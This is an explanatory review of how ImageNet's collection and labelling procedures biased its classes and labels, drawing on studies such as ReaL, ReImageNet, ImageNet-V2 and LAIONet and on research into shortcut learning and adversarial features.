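| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 88.6% | 93.2% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Each class has at most 50 validation pictures, so a single picture accounts for at least two percentage points. The gap for "desktop computer" is still far too large to be chance.

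Beating the guesser on one class is weak evidence that a model has learned the labelling procedure's biases. If the labels are unbiased, the guesser's score is the highest achievable accuracy only on average over classes, not for each class as Beyer and colleagues describe it. A model could score 100% on "desktop computer" by giving that answer whenever it saw one, but it would lose those points on pictures that show a desktop computer and are labelled "monitor" or "desk".

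The comparison over many classes is more convincing. Beyer and colleagues kept the classes on which the guesser scores below 90%, since the other classes have few pictures with more than one valid label. They also dropped classes of closely related animals, because raters often misjudge those, so the extra labels could be mistakes. This left 253 classes. Some are near-synonyms, such as "bathtub" and "tub", and others are objects that often appear together, such as "hammer" and "nail". When the team sorted each model's accuracies on these classes from lowest to highest, the best models' curves lay entirely above the guesser's. A model could not easily get that result by favouring a few classes, unless its losses fell mostly on the other 747.

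Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling procedure. The test shows that the best models can predict which valid label a picture received, but not how they do it. A model that just named the most prominent object might also beat random guessing.

### Progress that the new labels do not reward

If models improve partly by choosing the original label among several valid ones, their accuracy on the original labels should rise faster than their ReaL accuracy. Switching an answer from "monitor" to "desktop computer" may raise a model's score on the original labels, but not on ReaL, which accepts both.

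Beyer and colleagues ranked their models by original accuracy and fitted a straight line to each half. Each extra point of original accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 points in the stronger half. The same change appears between individual models. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, original accuracy rose by 19.7 points and ReaL accuracy by 20.1. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, they rose by 12.3 and 7.6 points.

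Some flattening was inevitable because the original labels themselves score only 90.0% on ReaL. A model that matched every original label would score lower on ReaL than Noisy Student, which already reaches 90.6% with an original accuracy of 88.4%. Near the top of the original accuracy scale, models therefore gain accuracy by matching labels that ReaL's raters rejected.

So the strongest models also do more than copy the labels. Beyer and colleagues looked at pictures where a model and ImageNet disagreed and ReaL accepted only one of the two answers. ReaL accepted the model's answer in fewer than half of these cases for early models, but in more than half for the best ones. As with the tigers, a model trained on many correctly labelled pictures can give the right answer despite a few bad labels.

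The slope may partly reflect how the ReaL labels were made. The candidate labels shown to raters came from the predictions of six models, including BiT-L, so BiT-L's predictions were always among them, whereas a valid prediction from Noisy Student could be missing. This may be why the two models score almost the same on ReaL, although Noisy Student is 0.8 points ahead on the original labels.

### When the label is not the main object

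The guesser treats all valid labels as equal, but people usually prefer some labels to others. For 650 of Tsipras and colleagues' 2,156 multi-object pictures, most workers named something other than the original label as the main object. These 650 pictures allow a more direct comparison with human preference.

The models in the study, all trained on ImageNet, still predict the original label for these 650 pictures much more often than if they picked one of the objects at random. For the pickelhaube pictures, they output "pickelhaube", as the formula predicts, although workers mainly see a uniform.

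Tsipras and colleagues argue that the models must use features that people do not consider salient, and elsewhere they mention features to which people are "oblivious". "Oblivious" is too strong for this example, because a spiked helmet is easy to see and the workers confirmed that it was there. The workers disagree with the models only about which object the label should name. The models may also use subtler cues, such as backgrounds and textures, but we can't tell from the 650 pictures which cues they use.

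On multi-object pictures, the models score about ten points lower against the original labels than they do overall. That gap almost disappears when the label of any visible object counts as correct, so the models usually predict a label for something that is in the picture.

### Which models gain from corrected labels

The 2020 studies tested only or mostly models trained on ImageNet's labels. By 2026, researchers could compare these with models that had learned to recognise objects in other ways. If models learn label bias by training on the labels, correcting the labels should raise the scores of these other models more than those of ImageNet-trained models.

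Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 validation pictures that show at least one ImageNet-1k class, first against the original labels and then against ReImageNet. The three multimodal language models gained the most, with 5.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.4 for Google's Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Three versions of SigLIP, an image-text model, gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points. Among the supervised models, EfficientNetV2-XL gained 1.2 points, EfficientNet-L2 gained 0.7, and EVA-02, the strongest, gained 0.05.

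A model with more errors on the original labels can gain more from the new ones. GPT-5.4's predictions differ from 27.5% of the original labels, and EVA-02's from only 8.7%. Dividing each model's gain by its original error rate adjusts for this, and gives the share of its apparent errors that the correction removes, after subtracting new ones. The families still differ after this adjustment. The share is between 17% and 21% for the multimodal language models and the SigLIP models, and between 1% and 9% for the supervised models.

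EVA-02's tiny gain is the net result of two larger changes. Kisel and colleagues had earlier scored a similar set of models on 31,250 pictures from 625 classes, and they also reported how often each model was correct under both sets of labels. On those pictures, EVA-02 gains 5.7 points from answers that only the new labels accept and loses 5.8 points from answers that only the original labels accept. GPT-4o gains 9.6 and loses 3.6. More of EVA-02's original score than of GPT-4o's came from labels that the annotators later rejected.

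### How often models repeat a rejected label

The overlap between the two scores can be used to calculate how often each model gives a label that the annotators rejected. Kisel and colleagues do not report this rate, so the figures here are calculated from their published accuracies.

An answer that is correct only under the original labels must belong to a picture whose original label the annotators replaced. There are 2,972 such pictures: 1,894 with one new label and 1,078 with several. Together they make up 9.5% of the 31,250. (Another 1,345 pictures show no ImageNet-1k class at all. Kisel and colleagues count every answer to those as correct under the new labels, so they drop out of the subtraction.) The rate is therefore

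share of rejected labels repeated = (original accuracy − accuracy under both sets of labels) / 9.5%

For EVA-02, this is (90.13 − 84.37) / 9.51, or 61%. For GPT-4o, it is (76.40 − 72.79) / 9.51, or 38%, and for Qwen3-VL it is (68.74 − 65.87) / 9.51, or 30%.

The table adds five other models. The second column gives each model's accuracy on pictures with one label, which the annotators confirmed, as a measure of general strength. The last column shows how often each model gave one of the new labels for the same 2,972 pictures.

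| Model | Correct on confirmed single-label pictures | Repeats the rejected label | Gives a corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 96.4% | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (supervised) | 95.1% | 58% | 29% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL (supervised) | 92.7% | 55% | 28% |
| DINOv3 with ImageNet neighbours | 92.5% | 54% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2 giant (image-text) | 92.6% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal language model) | 86.1% | 38% | 38% |
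| Qwen3-VL (multimodal language model) | 77.8% | 30% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5 (multimodal language model) | 71.1% | 29% | 40% |

The rejected labels are not random, so a model should match them more often than once in a thousand pictures, the rate for labels chosen at random from 1,000 classes. Many are near misses, such as the wrong breed of dog, and a model can make the same mistake without having learned it from ImageNet. Some may be right. The rates of 30% to 38% for Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o give a rough idea of how often a model matches a rejected label for these reasons.

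When the models do not repeat the rejected label, EVA-02 gives a corrected one 72% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and Qwen3-VL 56%. However, EVA-02 repeats the rejected label more often than the other two.

The DINOv3 result shows that the errors have a pattern. DINOv3 learned to represent pictures without any labels. To classify a picture, Kisel and colleagues found the 11 training pictures with the most similar DINOv3 representations and used their ImageNet labels. This method repeats 54% of the rejected labels, almost as many as EfficientNetV2-XL. A wrongly labelled validation picture must therefore often resemble training pictures that have the same label, so a model can learn the error as a rule without memorising the picture.

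Guo checks this on a wider range of models and on all the classes. Among the pictures whose labels ReImageNet rejects, the median ImageNet classifier repeats the original label for 47%. This is lower than the rates for the three supervised models above, but Guo includes weaker networks, as well as pictures of wild animals and pictures with no valid class.

### Is the label simply the main object?

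The most obvious rival explanation for the guesser test result is that models name the main object in the picture. A search for "desktop computer" mostly returns pictures of desktop computers, with the monitor and keyboard as parts of the scene, and a sensible person might also choose "desktop computer" as the label. A model that did the same could beat the random guesser without learning anything peculiar to ImageNet.

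Kisel and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their totals imply that SigLIP 2 giant gave the original label for at least 70% of the 10,756 multi-label pictures where the annotators accepted that label. Guessing at random among each picture's accepted labels would match the original at most 50% of the time. SigLIP 2 learned from web captions and was given only the class names, so a model can beat random guessing by a wide margin without training on ImageNet's labels. EfficientNetV2-XL, which did train on those labels and is about as strong, does hardly better on multi-label pictures.

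Search engines find pictures partly through the text around them, and SigLIP 2 may also have succeeded because it learned from similar text. Someone who posts a photograph of a soldier in a spiked helmet may well mention the helmet and leave out the uniform. The model could then share a bias with the original searches without being trained on their results. Either way, beating the guesser is weak evidence that a model learned its biases from ImageNet in particular.

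The 650 pictures from Tsipras and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because their original labels don't name what most workers considered the main object. These pictures make up 30% of the multi-object pictures, so the explanation could apply to much of the other 70%. But the study didn't include an image-text model for comparison, and a model trained on captions might also predict "pickelhaube".

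Volkov and colleagues provide a small test with newer models. Their annotators marked objects as dominant if a viewer would notice them immediately. In 323 multi-label pictures, all the dominant objects have the same label. Gemma 4 gives that label for 82% of these pictures, GPT-5.4 for 80%, EVA-02 for 74% and EfficientNetV2-XL for 63%. On multi-label pictures in general, EVA-02 names a valid object 91% of the time and GPT-5.4 77%. EVA-02 thus seems better than GPT-5.4 at finding objects but no better at choosing the one people notice.

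This evidence is weak, however, because annotators added the "dominant" mark partway through the project, mainly for crowded pictures, and Qwen3-VL reaches only 68%. The multimodal language models also had an advantage over supervised classifiers, because their instructions asked for the dominant object and a supervised classifier can't take instructions.

The main-object explanation does not apply to the rejected labels, because the annotators judged that the object named by the original label was not in the picture.

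### Does the label hold knowledge that the raters lack?

The annotators who rejected an original label could be wrong, and a model that predicts that label may be correct.

This explanation accounts for much of the older evidence. On the 1,327 single-object pictures for which Tsipras and colleagues' workers preferred another label, EVA-02 agrees with the workers only 16% of the time. When Volkov and colleagues rescored these pictures with ReImageNet's labels, EVA-02's accuracy rose to 77%. GPT-5.4, which is much less tied to ImageNet's labels, also rose, from 29% to 58%. The crowd workers had probably rejected many correct labels, which the trained annotators then restored, so the 16% figure probably makes EVA-02's label bias look more severe than it is.

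ReaL shows the same pattern. On 3,583 pictures where ReaL has a single label that differs from the original, EVA-02's accuracy rises from 30% to 71% under ReImageNet, and GPT-5.4's from 38% to 58%. Raters' mistakes may therefore explain some of the gap between original and ReaL accuracy, and so some of the falling slope. The guesser test is less vulnerable to these mistakes because it leaves out closely related animals.

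ReImageNet may err in the other direction. Its annotators worked through the pictures class by class, so they probably knew the original label and may have accepted it too readily when in doubt. The labels they did reject should therefore be fairly safe to use for measuring bias. However, a second look at some of the hardest cases showed that the annotators' first corrections were often wrong.

The weasel-family pictures avoid this problem because an expert relabelled them. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 of these pictures, using "domestic ferret" as the new class name. The expert agreed with the original label for 112 and rejected it for 47. On the 112 confirmed pictures, EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 giant did about equally well, getting 101 and 104 right.

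On the other 47 pictures, the models differ sharply. The published percentages imply that EVA-02 gives the expert's label for 27 and the rejected label for 16, while SigLIP 2 giant gives the expert's label for 42 and the rejected label for four. GPT-4o gives the rejected label for three. The two EfficientNet models are similar to EVA-02, giving the rejected label for 15 and 18.

Domestic ferrets account for much of the gap. GPT-4o recognises all 65 animals that the expert identified as domestic ferrets, while EVA-02 recognises 39. The new class name probably helped the models that read class names. The sample is also small and covers one family of animals whose ImageNet labels are unusually bad, so the gap may differ in size for other classes. But the annotators' ignorance cannot explain the gap unless the expert was also wrong.

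### Do stronger models match any label more often?

EVA-02 recognises objects better than GPT-4o in these tests, with 96% accuracy on confirmed single-label pictures against GPT-4o's 86%. A stronger model should match more labels of every kind, including wrong labels that are close to the truth and rejected labels that were in fact right. The gap between 61% and 38% therefore overstates how much EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's labels.

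An early study suggests that a model's general strength doesn't fully explain how often it matches ImageNet's labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared models on wrongly labelled pictures for which crowd workers had agreed on a replacement label. Larger networks matched the wrong original labels more often than smaller ones, but matched the corrected labels less often. Greater general strength should have raised both kinds of match. If such pictures became only 6% more prevalent in the test, the small ResNet-18 would outscore the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

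The way Northcutt and colleagues chose the pictures limits what we can conclude from this. Their algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect labels and suggest replacements, so the sample favours pictures for which those predictions differed from ImageNet's labels. This could make larger networks look worse than they would on a random sample of labelling errors. But it should have helped ResNet-50 against ResNet-18, which makes the result for those two networks harder to dismiss.

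Three of the 2026 models can be compared more fairly, because each scores about 92.5% on pictures with a confirmed single label. SigLIP 2 giant, which did not train on ImageNet's labels, repeats 48% of the rejected ones. DINOv3, which takes its labels from the training set, repeats 54%, and EfficientNetV2-XL repeats 55%. With 2,972 pictures, a gap of six or seven points is well beyond chance. Accuracy therefore explains most of the gap between Qwen3-VL's 30% and EVA-02's 61%, but exposure to ImageNet's labels seems to add several points at any given level of accuracy.

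The estimate is rough because equal accuracy on clean pictures does not guarantee equal ability on difficult ones. SigLIP 2 may also have learned some of the searches' biases from its captions, in which case the true effect of the labelling procedure is larger than seven points.

Even an effect of this size can change a ranking. On the original labels, EfficientNetV2-XL leads SigLIP 2 giant by 1.1 points, and 0.7 of those points come from repeating more of the rejected labels. On the corrected labels, SigLIP 2 giant leads by 0.6. The order also reverses on Volkov and colleagues' full set, where EfficientNetV2-XL leads by 0.3 points on the original labels and trails by 0.8 on the corrected ones.

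## Why do ImageNet's pictures of one class look so alike?

The searches and the yes-or-no check decided which pictures ImageNet contains, as well as how it labels them. Most photographs of teapots never came up in a search for "teapot", and workers rejected most of the results. If the remaining pictures differ systematically from teapot pictures in general, the dataset has selection bias, even if every label is correct.

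To test how varied ImageNet's pictures were, Deng and colleagues averaged each class's pictures into one image. Varied pictures average to a grey blur, which compresses into a smaller file than a sharp image. By this measure, four of ImageNet's mammal classes were more varied than the same classes in Caltech101, an older collection, and about as varied as those in its successor, Caltech256. ImageNet could still be much less varied than the web its pictures came from.

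### The view people choose to post

Part of the similarity existed before any worker saw the pictures. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that people agree on the best view of an object, called its canonical view. For a horse, it is a side view from slightly off the axis. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss searched Google Images for the 12 objects used in the original psychology experiment and sorted the top results by viewpoint. For 11 of them, the most common view was the one people had rated best, or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view had the second-best rating.

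Mezuman and Weiss attribute the similarity to the people who post pictures. Someone who wants a photograph of a shoe for a web page will pick one that looks like a good photograph of a shoe. The search engine may add to the effect by ranking such pictures first, and counting the top results cannot separate the two causes.

They then used a partly automatic method to find the most common views in ImageNet itself. These were usually the canonical views too, although nobody had told the workers to prefer any view. In more than 60% of the categories they examined, the most common view was straight from the side or the front. For cats and apes, it was often just the face.

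### Collecting the pictures again

Workers then checked the pictures, and an attempt to repeat this step showed how much it matters. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a new test set of 10,000 pictures, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for each class's WordNet synonyms, mainly among pictures from the year after ImageNet-1k's release in July 2012, and gathered 208,145 candidates. At least ten workers judged each candidate in the CONTAINS task.

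The team also mixed in original validation pictures, so the same crowd gave both sets a selection frequency. Some classes scored much higher than others. Pictures of African elephants mostly had frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0, while those of nails (the fastener) scored lower because many workers were thinking of fingernails. To make the new set comparable, for each class the team sorted the old pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

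Finally, the team looked through every picture and replaced unsuitable ones, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues. The original validation set had fewer such pictures, so the team swapped some for pictures of live sharks.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of the best model of the time, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance could explain about one point of this drop at most.

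Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on their new pictures because these were slightly harder than the old ones, although they had tried to match the two sets. They also considered overfitting, since researchers had tuned their models against the same validation pictures for years and may have fitted them to those pictures in particular. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

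"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" drew two more test sets from the same candidate pictures to see how the choice of pictures affects models' accuracy. One used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten pictures selected most often in each class.

| Version of ImageNet-V2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
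| Matched to the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The three sets come from the same source, and the team checked all their labels by hand. The sets differ only in how readily workers recognised the class, but that difference changes average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range among all the neural networks in the study that were better than AlexNet. A strict check therefore keeps pictures that are easy for models as well as for people.

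The first row of the table is puzzling, however, because the matched set should have been slightly easier, if anything. Its pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation pictures, based on votes from the same crowd.

### How noisy votes let in harder pictures

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* attributes this to measurement error. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would accept it. Pictures chosen for their high estimates therefore tend to have true frequencies below those estimates.

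Suppose that half the candidates for a class have a true frequency of 0.6 and half have 0.9. Ten workers vote on each picture, and the researchers keep those with at least eight yes votes. A 0.9 picture passes 93% of the time and a 0.6 picture 17% of the time, so 15.2% of the kept pictures are of the weaker kind. The true average of the kept pictures is

0.848 × 0.9 + 0.152 × 0.6 ≈ 0.85

The votes used to select the kept pictures average about 0.90. Ten new workers would give the same pictures an average of about 0.85, because the weaker pictures that passed by chance would tend to score lower in a second vote. With 40 workers and the same 80% threshold, fewer than 1% of the kept pictures would be of the weaker kind.

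The same luck makes it harder to match two sets of pictures by their votes. In this example, candidates with eight votes out of ten have a true average of 0.78. If only one candidate in ten were of the weaker kind, that average would be 0.88. The original validation pictures had already passed one check, so they resemble this cleaner group, while the new Flickr candidates resemble the first. A new picture with eight votes is therefore probably less clear than the old picture it was meant to match.

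The paper also works this out for a simplified case in which true frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. Let α and β be the parameters of the candidates' curve, and let α + 1 and β be those of ImageNet's. If n workers vote on each picture, the matched set is a mixture of two parts:

- a share n / (n + α + β) has the same true frequencies as ImageNet
- a share (α + β) / (n + α + β) has the same true frequencies as the unfiltered candidates

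When α = β = 2, ten workers produce a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the raw search results. Forty workers make it 91% like ImageNet, but no finite number of workers makes it 100%.

To check this on the real pictures, the team collected up to 40 new votes for each ImageNet-V2 picture and for a sample of the original validation pictures. The old pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team accepted only workers with a good record. But the workers did not know which set a picture came from, so the change in workers should not have created the gap. Recht and colleagues' votes also support the explanation, because the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when the team repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten.

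The next step was to estimate how accurate models would be on ImageNet-V2 if its pictures had ImageNet's true frequencies. This corrected accuracy is the sum, over all frequencies s, of

(accuracy on ImageNet-V2 pictures with frequency s) × (share of ImageNet pictures with frequency s)

Putting the new measured frequencies into this formula cut the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are still noisy, so the team tried two more corrections. The first, called the jackknife, leaves out one vote at a time to estimate how much the noise distorts the result, and gave a loss of 4.6 points. The second fits curves to estimate the true frequencies, and gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points arise because the images in the new set are slightly less clear to people than those in the old one.

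The remaining 3.6 points may also be partly due to how the pictures were chosen. Some workers say yes more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. Two groups of workers, years apart, approved the original pictures, while only one group approved the new ones. However, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves, and the three methods give somewhat different answers.

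The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' finding that stronger models lose less accuracy on the new set than weaker ones. After the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the old set comes with 1.01 points on the new one, give or take 0.09. There is still no sign of the diminishing returns that overfitting would produce.

ImageNet-V2 is a less useful check on the labels because its pictures got their labels the same way ImageNet's did. Volkov and colleagues conclude that it inherited ImageNet's structural problems at a similar rate.

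### Selection by picture and selection by caption

In ImageNet-V2, the strictness of the check varies, but workers still look at the pictures. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would have looked like if its pictures had been chosen by their captions alone.

They describe the two procedures with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In both graphs, arrows run from the class to the picture and to the text around it. When pictures are chosen by their captions, only the text has an arrow to the decision to keep the picture. For ImageNet, the picture also has an arrow to that decision, because workers saw it before they voted.

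The effect of the second arrow follows from Bayes' rule. Let p(x | y) be the probability of picture x among all pictures of class y. Among the pictures that someone kept, the probability becomes

p(x | y, kept) = p(x | y) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | y)

The fraction is the chance of keeping this picture divided by the average chance for the class. If workers look at the pictures, it is above 1 for clear, typical pictures and below 1 for odd ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all teapot pictures are typical and half unusual, and workers accept 90% of the typical ones and 30% of the unusual ones. Typical pictures then make up 75% of the teapot pictures in the dataset.

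If the choice depends only on whether the caption mentions a teapot, and typical and unusual pictures are equally likely to have such a caption, the fraction is 1 for both. The dataset stays half typical and half unusual, as in p(x | y). Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck because only what it conveys about the picture can affect the choice.

That argument holds only if captions mention the class equally often for all kinds of picture. Shirali and Hardt think this is roughly true because they did not search for visual descriptions such as "red" or "from above". But people caption what they find worth mentioning. A photograph with a teapot in one corner may be captioned "our new kitchen", so a search of captions for teapots will miss it. Selecting by caption therefore probably favours prominent objects too, though less than selecting by eye.

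### LAIONet

To test this, Shirali and Hardt used LAION-400M, which contains 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. They kept a picture for a class if the picture's text contained one of the synonyms in that class's synset, which left 21 million pictures.

Many of these words had the wrong meaning. "Puma" is a synonym in the cougar synset, but on the web it usually refers to the sportswear brand. Shirali and Hardt therefore also used CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, to compare each text with the synset's name and definition. CLIP turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Shirali and Hardt required a similarity of at least 0.82, the highest threshold that still covered most classes.

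LAIONet leaves out pictures whose texts matched several classes, pictures that LAION had marked as unsafe, and pictures with the class name written in them. It has 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation set, and most of the strongest models lost at least 10. These figures give every class equal weight. Weighting classes by their size in LAIONet lowers the LAIONet scores by another 5 to 10 points, but it also lowers scores on ImageNet, so this further loss reflects which classes are common on the web, not how varied their pictures are.

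Shirali and Hardt measured variety by computing the similarity of CLIP embeddings for pairs of pictures from the same class. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. Models tended to lose the most accuracy in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

Models' errors suggest what is missing from ImageNet. Its pillows are mostly rectangular, and models struggled with other shapes. They also struggled with statues of Egyptian cats and with boletes (a kind of mushroom) in a frying pan. ImageNet's creators excluded some variety deliberately by instructing workers to leave out drawings and paintings, which LAIONet includes.

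In a few classes, the class name has a different meaning in LAIONet than in ImageNet. ImageNet's "brass" is a memorial plaque, but a web search for the word finds all kinds of brass objects. ImageNet's "grille" is the front of a car, while LAIONet's pictures include other grilles. A model that mislabels these other objects has still learned ImageNet's class correctly. Shirali and Hardt say these classes are too rare to have much effect on the overall result.

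### When CLIP both picks and judges

LAIONet might also be harder because its labels are worse or its objects are less visible. Shirali and Hardt tested this by having CLIP classify both sets without training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy differed by only about 2%, so at least for CLIP, LAIONet's pictures are not much harder. They also measured how similar each picture's CLIP embedding was to the embedding of its synset's text, and found about the same similarity in both sets.

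But CLIP had helped to choose the pictures. It learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so if it places a caption close to "teapot", it is likely to recognise the picture as a teapot. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that this may give CLIP an advantage. To reduce their reliance on it, they used MPNet, a text-only model, to build a second version with 831,000 pictures in 938 classes. ImageNet-trained models lost even more on this version (10 to 15 points), and its pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's in over 70% of the classes.

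They also tried keeping only the 50 pictures per class whose captions matched best, which is closer to the make-up of the validation set. Models that did well on ImageNet still lost 7 to 10 points.

The second version still uses CLIP to measure how alike two pictures are. LAION-400M also contains only pictures whose CLIP embedding had a similarity of at least 0.3 with that of their text. Because of this filter, LAIONet's causal graph also has an arrow from the picture to the decision to keep it. The filter probably makes LAIONet less varied than a set chosen by caption alone, in which case the true contrast with ImageNet is larger. Mislabelled pictures may explain some of the lost accuracy. Human raters could check how many LAIONet labels are wrong, but Shirali and Hardt report only their own inspection of examples.

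*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a comparison of image generators, rebuilds the set from a newer release of LAION, again using CLIP to rank the candidate pictures. Its version has 25,251 pictures in 757 classes, with up to 70 per class.

### Did looking at the pictures cause the sameness?

LAIONet and ImageNet also differ in source and date, so a gap between them is not enough to show that ImageNet's pictures look alike because people selected them by eye. Shirali and Hardt add three experiments to test this explanation.

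Of the three versions of ImageNet-V2, the one with the lowest selection frequency had the most varied classes, about as varied as LAIONet's. As the selection frequency rose, the pictures in each class became more alike, approaching the similarity of ImageNet's. All three versions come from the same Flickr candidates, so this is the best evidence that the workers' choices narrowed the classes. The comparison depends only on the order of the selection frequencies, not their exact values, so noise in the votes matters less here.

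The same comparison suggests that the workers were not the only cause. The least selective version was meant to match ImageNet, and its selection frequency is within five points of ImageNet's in both measurements, but its pictures are noticeably more varied. The order of the search results may explain some of the difference. Recht and colleagues took Flickr's results in order of upload date because they worried that Flickr's relevance ranking might use models trained on ImageNet. The original searches may have returned the most relevant pictures first, and a relevant picture of a teapot is probably a typical one. Shirali and Hardt also mention that search engines may have used the pictures' visual features.

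For their second experiment, Shirali and Hardt used the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's pictures. If text alone had decided the selection, these texts should fit their classes well. Most do, but a sizeable minority do not. For the texts that fit worst, at least 5% of the other synsets were on average a better match than the right one. Shirali and Hardt infer that something besides the text led to the selection of these pictures. This evidence is weaker, because a search engine can find a picture through a single tag even if the rest of the text is unrelated. The recovered text may also be incomplete.

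The third experiment matched each of these Flickr texts to the LAION picture with the closest text. The LAION pictures were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes. This suggests that the pictures themselves played a part in ImageNet's selection, since similar texts should otherwise have led to similarly varied pictures. Many of the texts matched only loosely, and stricter matching brought the new set closer to ImageNet but never removed the gap. Matching the texts also doesn't correct for the difference in sources, since people who share photographs on Flickr may take different pictures from those on the web at large.

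Together, the experiments make it likely that ImageNet's pictures of one class look alike partly because workers chose them by eye. They do not show how much of the similarity came from the workers and how much from the search engines or the people who posted the pictures.

### One planetarium, 34 times

Selection can also make a class narrow by accident. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation pictures labelled "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training set also has many pictures of it, but includes a much wider range of other planetariums. A model that recognised only the Buenos Aires planetarium would still score 68% on the class in validation.

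A difference in sources may explain both this case and the kayaks that fill the "canoe" validation pictures. According to Recht and colleagues, the training pictures came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation pictures came almost entirely from Flickr.

Over all 1,000 classes, these differences seem to matter little. For each of five groups of 50,000 training pictures, Recht and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining pictures and the validation set, then tested it on the group. The label was among the model's first five guesses for 92.6% of the pictures in each group, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet-50 tested on the validation set in the usual way. Counting five guesses may hide some confusions, such as a kayak that the model first calls a paddle. But a large general shift between the training and validation sets would probably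 still have shown up, which suggests that classes like "planetarium" and "canoe" are exceptions or that their effects largely cancel out.

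## What other cues do models use that people would reject, and why?

When the pictures of a class look alike, they often have other things in common besides the object. If many photographs of hummingbirds also show a feeder, a model can learn to label any picture of a feeder "hummingbird". Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the label in the dataset but is not what people mean by the class.

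*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't transfer to harder conditions. These are mostly the same cues that people would reject, although a cue can keep working everywhere and still strike people as the wrong reason for an answer. The training data alone can't show which cues will fail to transfer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

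### Useful features that people cannot see

Some predictive cues are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

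E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over pictures. A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change δ that someone could make to each picture:

E[smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features take the values +1 and −1 on ordinary pictures. Feature A matches the label on 90% of them and feature B on 95%, so their averages are 0.8 and 0.9. If a change too small to notice can shift A by 0.1 but B by 2, the worst-case averages are 0.7 for A and −1.1 for B. Feature B predicts the label better on ordinary pictures, but anyone who can alter the pixels can make it indicate the wrong class.

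Ilyas and colleagues argue that features like B explain many adversarial examples, which are pictures altered imperceptibly to make a model misclassify them. To test this, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they altered the pixels of a dog picture very slightly until a trained model classified it as a cat, and saved it with the label "cat". They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with their usual labels.

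They did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and with ImageNet pictures grouped into a few broad classes. In one version, they chose each picture's target at random. In the other, they gave all pictures of a class the same target, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat".

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
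| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, one target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the model got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. A model that had learned from what people see in these pictures would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of each class. With random targets, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the alterations can make those features correlate slightly with the new labels.

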